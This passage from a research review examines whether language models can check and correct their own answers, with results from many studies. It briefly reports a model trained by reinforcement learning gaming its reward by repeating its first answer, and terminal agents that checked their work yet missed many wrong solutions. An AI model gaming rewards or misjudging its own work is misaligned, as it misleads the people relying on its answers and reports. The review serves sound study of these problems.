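| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The last row combines two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam instead. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly in all three columns. Mistral and Haiku each gained two or three points on the 200-question exam, or five or six questions.

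Much of the gain on the written BBEH questions may be due to a weak first prompt, which asked for an exact short answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. The revision may therefore have helped by letting the model write out its working, as probably happened with Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point gain on GSM8K. Gains were smaller on the multiple-choice questions, though their prompts had the same flaw, so either those questions need less working or something else also contributed. On the exam, the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning.

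Stav and colleagues also looked at which kinds of question gained the most. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 BBEH tasks from 1 to 100 on how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task requires. The table shows some of these tasks, with the change in accuracy averaged over all models.

| BBEH task | Ease of checking | Reasoning needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
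| Zebra puzzles (deducing who owns what from clues) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (working out who tells the truth) | 62 | 89 | +13.4 |
| Time arithmetic | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Sports questions | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Across all 23 tasks, the gain from a self-check tended to be larger when the answer was easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and when the task involved more reasoning (0.54). A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The gain was almost unrelated to initial accuracy, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect how many errors the model had to fix.

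The first prompt may have kept the models from working things out. That could explain the correlation with reasoning, because tasks that need the most reasoning would lose the most. It may also explain the correlation with ease of checking, since counting, sorting and arithmetic are easy to check and much easier to do with written working. A rerun in which the first prompt also allowed step-by-step reasoning would show how much of either correlation remains. Ease of checking was also a weak predictor for two of the models, with correlations of 0.26 for Mistral and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

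The pattern is still useful as a rough guide. A movie recommendation has no condition that the model can test, so a self-check mostly gives the model a chance to change its answer.

### Word games

Stav and colleagues used three word games to test whether a check can work as a second opinion when several moves are reasonable. In Codenames, the model receives six words and must give a one-word clue that leads a partner to three of them and away from the other three. The partner gains a point for each right word and loses one for each wrong word.

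| Model | Clues changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.4% | 1.890 | 2.068 |
| Mistral Large | 47.8% | 1.178 | 1.215 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.2% | 0.950 | 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.0% | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.889 |

Haiku replaced nearly every clue and did worse, while Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved. Frequent revision therefore isn't harmful by itself, although Stav and colleagues suggest that a rate as high as Haiku's is a warning sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting. Haiku's new clues were on average slightly worse than its old ones, and because it changed almost all of them, it kept few of the good ones.

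In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. A correct first guess scores 1 and a failure scores 0, with later correct guesses scoring in between. Flash Lite changed 45% of its guesses and raised its score from 0.088 to 0.275, and Haiku's score rose from 0.307 to 0.365. These gains fit the idea that checkable tasks benefit, because a player can test each guess against the earlier feedback. Mistral's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, but it essentially never changed a guess, so the difference must come from variation between games.

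In Hangman, DeepSeek's score rose from 42.5% to 51.7% with a self-check, although the model changed fewer than one guess in ten. The other models each gained less than three percentage points, which could be chance. In both Wordle and Hangman, the self-check prompt said that another player had suggested the guess, so these games don't quite test how a model reviews an answer it knows is its own.

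### A wider comparison of methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek R1. The table gives averages over the models for three methods that use no outside information and for an ordinary request to reason step by step.

| Test | First answer | Step by step | RCI | Chain-of-Verification | Self-Refine |
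|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | 83.3% | 79.7% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 61.2% | 60.2% | 67.1% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1% | 72.6% | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 16.5% | 20.0% | 37.4% | 40.7% |

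The GPQA result is the least convincing in the table, though Tie and colleagues cite it to support their conclusion that self-correction helps most on complex tasks. GPQA normally has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the first answers scored less than that. The first prompt or the way the researchers extracted the answers was probably faulty, and a second call may have fixed the format along with some of the reasoning.

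On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the same gain as either of the two better methods. The gains on AQuA and MATH are stronger evidence for self-checks. On 150 MATH problems, step-by-step reasoning used about 1,800 tokens per problem and scored 69.5%, while Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 and scored 75.0%. This is one of the few comparisons in which both methods used nearly the same number of tokens, and the self-check solved about eight more problems. But step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score on MATH, which is unusual for maths and suggests that it was a weak baseline. A majority vote would have been a stronger one.

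The method made a large difference. Reflexion without its usual outside feedback lowered scores by 10 to 19 points on every test in the table except GPQA. Tie and colleagues think weaker models kept repeating wrong answers.

With Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 36.0% of wrong answers on AQuA and spoiled 8.0% of right ones, which the paper describes as a high rate of correction and a low rate of misjudgment. Claude's initial accuracy on AQuA was 81.3%, so the formula from the previous section gives a gain of only about a quarter of a percentage point. On HotpotQA, the rates were 52.1% and 6.7% and Claude started at 88.3%, so the gain is about as small. These estimates are rough because the answers Claude checked came from several models.

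### Free answers and multiple choice

The effect of a self-check also depends on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* compares the two forms on the same questions. One set of questions is about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other is factual questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Six small and mid-sized models answered each question and then reviewed their answers for up to five rounds.

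The models often changed their free-form answers. The early changes were mostly useful, but in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they rarely changed their answers, so they kept most of their wrong answers as well as their right ones. The researchers suggest that a model has trouble switching to an option it initially rated as unlikely, whereas in a free-form answer it can rephrase or add what was missing.

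Multiple-choice answers aren't always this stable. GPT-3.5 lost half of its CommonsenseQA score in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and Haiku changed more than a quarter of its multiple-choice answers on BBEH from right to wrong or the reverse. The wording of the check is a likely reason. The six models were mildly asked to review their previous responses, while GPT-3.5 was told to find problems. CommonsenseQA may also make switching more likely, because its wrong options are often loosely related to the question.

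### Biased or harmful replies

Researchers have found more consistent benefits when the aim is to make replies less biased or offensive, which they call moral self-correction. The term covers both adding an instruction to the first prompt and asking the model to review a draft. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues found that telling a model not to be biased strongly reduced bias on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. The effect appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters and generally grew with size and with training from human feedback. The researchers think that larger models follow instructions better and have learned more about what people consider harmful. But such an instruction can work without any review of a draft, so it is closer to a better first prompt than to a self-check.

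In the other procedure, the model revises a draft. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a typical request to revise the previous reply to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic".

Making a reply more polite is easier for a model than correcting a proof. Huang and colleagues point out that models can judge fairly well whether a reply is inappropriate, even though they struggle to find errors in their reasoning. A request for politeness also describes the result the model should aim for, whereas "check your answer" doesn't indicate what the right answer is. The model can make the reply more polite without first finding a fault in it.

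Research on the models' internals supports this reading. The 2025 study found that the request shifts the model's internal vectors in interpretable directions. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) reports that instructions helped most when the model already ranked the right answer first, so they may mainly strengthen an existing preference. The paper calls the correction superficial because the vectors in the middle of the model still carried much of the immoral content even when the reply looked better.

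A superficial correction may be enough if the user cares only about the text of the reply. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the correction is superficial and still treats the method as effective against toxic speech and social bias. The superficiality matters more if people want to rely on the ability in new situations. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that a model with a built-in ability to correct itself should be more sensitive to moral signals than to immoral ones. The researchers tested this partly by having models tell their own replies apart, and concluded that current models lack this built-in ability.

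## Why models overlook their own mistakes

A self-check can fail because the model doesn't notice that its answer is wrong, notices an error but doesn't find the faulty step, or finds the step but doesn't fix it. Most self-check experiments score only the final answer, which doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

### Finding the faulty step and repairing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models find mistakes separately from how well they repair them. The researchers had PaLM 2, a Google model, write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each. In one puzzle, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It compared "phone" and "ponderosa" correctly but left "hypochlorite" out of the order it wrote in the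 next step. The final answer was still right, so finding a faulty step is a different task from noticing a wrong answer.

People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. It got this score by answering yes or no for one step at a time. When it wrote out its reasoning about each step first, the score fell to 43.4%, probably because more writing gave it more chances to label a correct step as a mistake.

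To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its answers, the researchers gave it the location of its first mistake. They deleted that step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it finish the solution. For comparison, they also restarted solutions from a random step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Puzzle | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
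|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Giving the model the correct location of a mistake clearly helped, and at most 11% of the right answers on any puzzle became wrong. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model restarted at the right place, so repair was also far from reliable.

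Newer models are much better at finding mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same puzzles to reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* OpenAI's o3 found the step containing the mistake in 64% to 92% of solutions, depending on the puzzle, and beat GPT-4's best result on all five. In simulations by Tyen and colleagues, once the mistake was located correctly 60% to 70% of the time, restarting from that step fixed a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled on most puzzles. o3 reaches that level, though on simple puzzles and with an older model's mistakes.

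*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measures whether models notice their own mistakes. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and the researcher then tested them on the ones they had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Fixed | Fixed with a location hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

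Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many answers as it recognised as wrong. It probably solved the problems again without identifying the errors in its first attempts. GPT-3.5's high score for noticing errors is hard to interpret because the test included only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

The models generated these location hints themselves, and a wrong hint can mislead them, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that a known location helps. The paper states that hints hurt all three models, but its figures show DeepSeek going from five fixes to eight.

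*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents working in a computer's command line checked their work 99.5% of the time but noticed only 61% of their wrong solutions. They also left many of the errors they noticed unfixed, even though they could run commands to test their work.

### The same error in two places

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because where the error appears keeps it from using that knowledge. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply. One model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply without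 a correction when the error was in the reply itself.

The blind spot measures how much worse a model does when the error is in its own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

On very simple questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%. A blind spot of 0% would mean that the model was equally accurate in both cases.

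Tsui tested 14 open models that were not running as reasoning models, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows how often the models answered correctly on three sets of questions. The second set uses mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into correct solutions, and the third uses mistakes that a language model actually made.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | The same, plus "Wait" |
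|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The averages combine models with very different correction rates. On the very simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%.

The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can be large even when few of the failures depend on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. On the harder maths, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own reply. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model also failed to correct about 82% of the errors in the user's message.

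Whether an error appears in the user's message or in the model's own answer changes more than who seems to have made it. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after its own finished answer it would most naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Neither version asks the model to check anything, so the benchmark measures whether models correct themselves spontaneously, not how they respond to a self-check prompt.

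### "Wait" and the training data

The last column of the table shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This word, which researchers have also used to make models reason for longer, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. The models must therefore have been able to fix many of the errors they had overlooked.

"Wait" also suggests that there is an error, and every case in this benchmark contains one. The result therefore doesn't show how many right answers the word would turn wrong, which matters a great deal for a real self-check. "Are you sure?" also fixed many of Llama 3.1 8B's errors but lowered its overall score.

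Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, which mostly contains polished answers without corrections. In five ordinary training datasets, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because reasoning texts are much longer and "but" has many other uses.

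A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, almost none of them about maths, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On grade-school maths, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where the share it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

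The model's residual stream also differs depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it from the model's vector at the end of the error, so that the model processed its own text more like a user's. Llama 3.1 8B then corrected 25.8% of the grade-school errors in its reply, while subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the vector in this direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

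### Errors the model made itself

In all of these tests, the model had not made the errors in its reply. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. If position were the main reason that models overlook their own mistakes, they should have caught most of them there.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, corrected 65.2% of the grade-school maths errors inserted in the user's message, but only 9.9% of its own errors on a separate set of maths problems. Some of those problems were very hard, but excluding the two olympiad-level sources raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%. All the models in this test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

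Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that range may be too high, because a model that tries a problem again will sometimes get it right by luck. The remaining errors could come from missing knowledge or some other obstacle that a change of position doesn't remove.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap between artificial and natural mistakes. They trained three small models on worked solutions with artificial mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new artificial mistakes and on natural ones, which the same base models had made after ordinary training.

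| Model and task | Artificial mistakes recognised | Natural mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, small Sudokus | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The program that generated the artificial mistakes could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly, so poor imitation doesn't explain the drop in multiplication. The two kinds of mistakes differ in context. Natural mistakes occur where the model takes a wrong step to be right, while a program inserts mistakes at random places, including many where the model would never have gone wrong.

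Even when a model recognised a natural mistake, it often couldn't correct it. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural multiplication mistakes but corrected only 40%. Sometimes its output stated that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

### Moving a claim to another message

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of position in a setting closer to an ordinary self-check. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning as it worked on a problem, and kept only the problems on which the model continued without correcting the claim. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and identify any wrong result.

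In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other versions, it also appeared word for word in a user's message, a tool's output, or a block marked as memory. A judge model decided whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often replies did so for some of the 12 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Thoughts only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
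|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one kind of copy produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 9 after correction for multiple comparisons. The best copy in each of those 10 raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, so a single problem shifts the rate by more than three points. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, but the largest effects are too big to be due to chance.

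In Chen and colleagues' tests of two models on maths, copies of the false claim did not make the final answers more accurate. With the claim only in its thoughts, Qwen2.5 72B answered correctly 77% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 70% of the time. None of the copies changed these figures significantly. For Llama, the memory copy led to the most explicit rejections (87%) but the fewest right answers (57%). The models had often recalculated the result correctly without mentioning the false claim. A copy in another message therefore exposes errors to someone reading the reply, but it doesn't help a user who only wants the right answer.

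To test whether the copy works simply by showing the model which claim to look at, the researchers placed the second copy in Qwen2.5 72B's thoughts instead. Explicit rejection rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was in memory. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but has not learned to treat part of its own thoughts as a separate statement that it can reject.

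The role label is only part of this effect, and the wording that presents the claim as information from elsewhere seems to matter as much. Putting the claim in plain brackets, with no role, raised the rate of explicit rejection to 33%. Keeping the memory version's role but replacing the word "memory" with a nonsense tag gave a rate of 30%, no better than brackets.

The method is also limited as a self-check because someone must already know which claim to copy, so it doesn't help the model find its mistakes. All the claims in the main comparison were false, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would wrongly reject true claims from the same sources.

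### Role labels or missing knowledge

The role-label explanation works well for errors that the model can easily recognise, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 struggled to find mistakes in PaLM 2's solutions, or why models missed about nine in ten of their own mistakes even when these seemed to come from a user.

If the explanation held for everyday errors, pasting the answer into a new session would be a simple remedy, because the model would see no sign of having written it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, after adding five errors to each. A review in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, and one in the original session found 28.3%. The new session raised fewer false alarms, but the difference in a score combining both measures could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song had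 first reported a clear advantage for the new session, but it disappeared when one run with unverifiable records was excluded. A review in a new session did beat a second review in the same session.

Other experiments hold the role constant and still find that models are too lenient with their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Each verifier received a problem and an answer from itself, a related model or an unrelated one. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated ones. Filtering answers with a verifier helped least when the verifier had written them and most when an unrelated model had.

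*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same leniency for questions about medical images. All six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were.

A likely reason is that a model approaches the problem the same way the second time, gets the same wrong answer and treats the match as confirmation. This can happen even when the model has learned every fact it needs, because it may misread the question both times. As with missing knowledge, changing the label on the answer won't help much, but using a different model or a software test might.

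### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes a further explanation, the error depth hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the few mistakes a strong model still makes are mostly "deep" ones, meaning misreadings and wrong approaches rather than arithmetic slips. The main evidence is that DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, fixed the smallest share of its errors.

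This evidence is weak. DeepSeek fixed 5 of only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, perhaps unreliably. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the pattern, since it fixed a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, even though more of its errors were deep (63% versus 38%).

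Selection may also explain part of the pattern. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems, so its errors come from the hardest 6%, where a second attempt is likely to fail whatever kind of mistake the first one contained. Comparing the models on problems they all got wrong would remove this difference.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some independent support from very difficult maths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in those by the other two. Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor results on its own work may be due to errors that were harder to see rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes.

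## Self-checking in reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models check their work without being asked. Their chains of thought contain many lines such as "Wait, let me check that", so a user who adds "double-check your answer" is asking for more of what the model already does. How much the extra request can help depends on how well the existing checks work.

### Training a second attempt

In 2024, many models still became less accurate when asked to revise their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct any errors in its solutions to 500 competition problems, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

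They first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of corrections. When every example turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones, probably because it had seen no examples of a right answer left unchanged. Adding such examples prevented most of these errors, but the model then corrected few wrong answers or none. The mistakes in the examples also differed from the ones the model made after training. It got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones.

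Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on answers it has just written. But a model can earn full reward on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and with a simple reward for right answers, the model learned to do this. Kumar and colleagues designed their method, SCoRe, to prevent it. In the first stage of training, the reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second answer's reward includes a bonus for progress:

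$$\text{reward for the second answer} = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
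| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Most of the improvement comes from a drop in the harm rate from 30% to 2%. The trained model still left about 85% of its errors uncorrected. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points before training and a gain of 4.4 points after it. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 61.8% with a single answer, would matter more to a user. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher, or 13 more problems out of 500, but took twice as many calls.

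The second call can still be a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all 32 were first answers, and by 10.5 points when half were first answers and half were corrections of them. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so later rounds may work less well.

### Forcing a model to continue

SCoRe still relies on a second prompt. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 instead check their work within one long answer. Usually, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, the model learns to check more, and nobody has to write examples of checking.

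Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a model can also learn this style from only 1,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on questions paired with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. To make the model think for longer, they replaced the token that ends its reasoning with "Wait".

In one example, the model counted the letter r in "raspberry", skipped a letter and concluded that there were two. After the forced "Wait", it reread the question, spelled out the word again and found three.

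The researchers also tried other words. The table shows accuracy when they blocked the end of the reasoning twice.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word lowered two of the scores, so more text alone did not help. But "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem out of 30. With more forcing, the best AIME score was 56.7%, two problems above the starting point, and accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Forcing the model to continue too many times could send it into repetitive loops.

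*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested the method on s1 and four other models. In one example, a model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after a second. s1's score began to fluctuate after the fourth "Wait", as the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem.

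A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, though, kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training, changed its answer more often, and its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 18.9% after the second "Wait", or about three more right answers in 90 attempts. Wu concludes that s1's reported link between longer thinking and higher accuracy comes mainly from runs in which the experimenters cut the reasoning short.

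This is a much weaker effect than "Wait" had in the blind spot experiments, where every answer contained a planted error.

### How often a check changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the checks that reasoning models run unprompted. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every place where the reasoning produced a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of these marks and agreed with 94% of them.

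After the models reached a first answer, more than 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most models, under 2% of these stretches turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Even a perfect check would confirm every right answer, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault by itself. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of two points means that checking removes about a tenth of its errors. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there are more errors to find.

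Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long, repetitive solutions makes models better. They took solutions that reached the right answer more than six times, cut them off after the answer's first, second or later appearance, and had the original model write an ending. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions. The training sets had the same number of tokens, so the set with the longest solutions covered half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

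The models trained on solutions with six appearances scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions show several ways to reach the same result. A model can therefore benefit from training on solutions with many checks without being good at catching its own errors.

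### Skipping needless checks

Kang and colleagues studied checks that come after a possible final answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at checks throughout the reasoning. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in four models' solutions, separating rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from rethinks, which change the approach. About a third of all steps were rechecks or rethinks. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of these steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier work.

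To find out which checks a model could skip, Long and colleagues built a collection of 10,000 past checks, each labelled by whether it had found an error. While the model works on a new problem, their system does the following:

1. A small classifier detects a sentence that starts a recheck.
2. A text search finds the 30 past checks whose surrounding mathematics is most similar.
3. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the system inserts "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step."
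4. The model continues from there.

The wording of the inserted sentence matters. One model started checking again almost immediately after a plain "No need to check". The system therefore switches its detector off for three steps after each intervention.

The next table compares selective skipping with stopping every recheck. Its figures are plain averages over five sets of maths problems and differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.

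| Model | Accuracy: normal | Stop every recheck | Stop selectively | Reasoning shortened by (all / selective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 14% / 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 11% / 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% | 14% / 10% |

Nearly all rechecks only confirm earlier work, but stopping all of them lowered each model's accuracy by between 1 and 2.5 points. The selective system avoided most or all of that loss and kept about three-quarters of the savings. Its small gains over the normal models could be due to chance, since its effect on individual problem sets ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.2, and two of the sets have only 30 problems each. The saving of up to 20.3% given in the paper's abstract comes from stopping every recheck, while the largest saving from the selective system was 16.8%.

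Kang and colleagues' own method is less selective. It stops the reasoning after the first plausible answer on problems where more checking seems unlikely to help. This reduced token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, perhaps because it also stops the model from reconsidering its answer.

### Shallow and deeper reflection

Some models also run a separate check after giving their answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined these checks in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mainly on competition maths. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, each time by changing the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

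A more useful reflection identifies why something went wrong. In one geometry problem, R1 calculated a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave the area of one part of it as 288. R1 then traced the error to its coordinates, which came from the code for drawing the figure. The figure was not to scale, so R1 started again without those coordinates. Chen and colleagues found few reflections of this kind.

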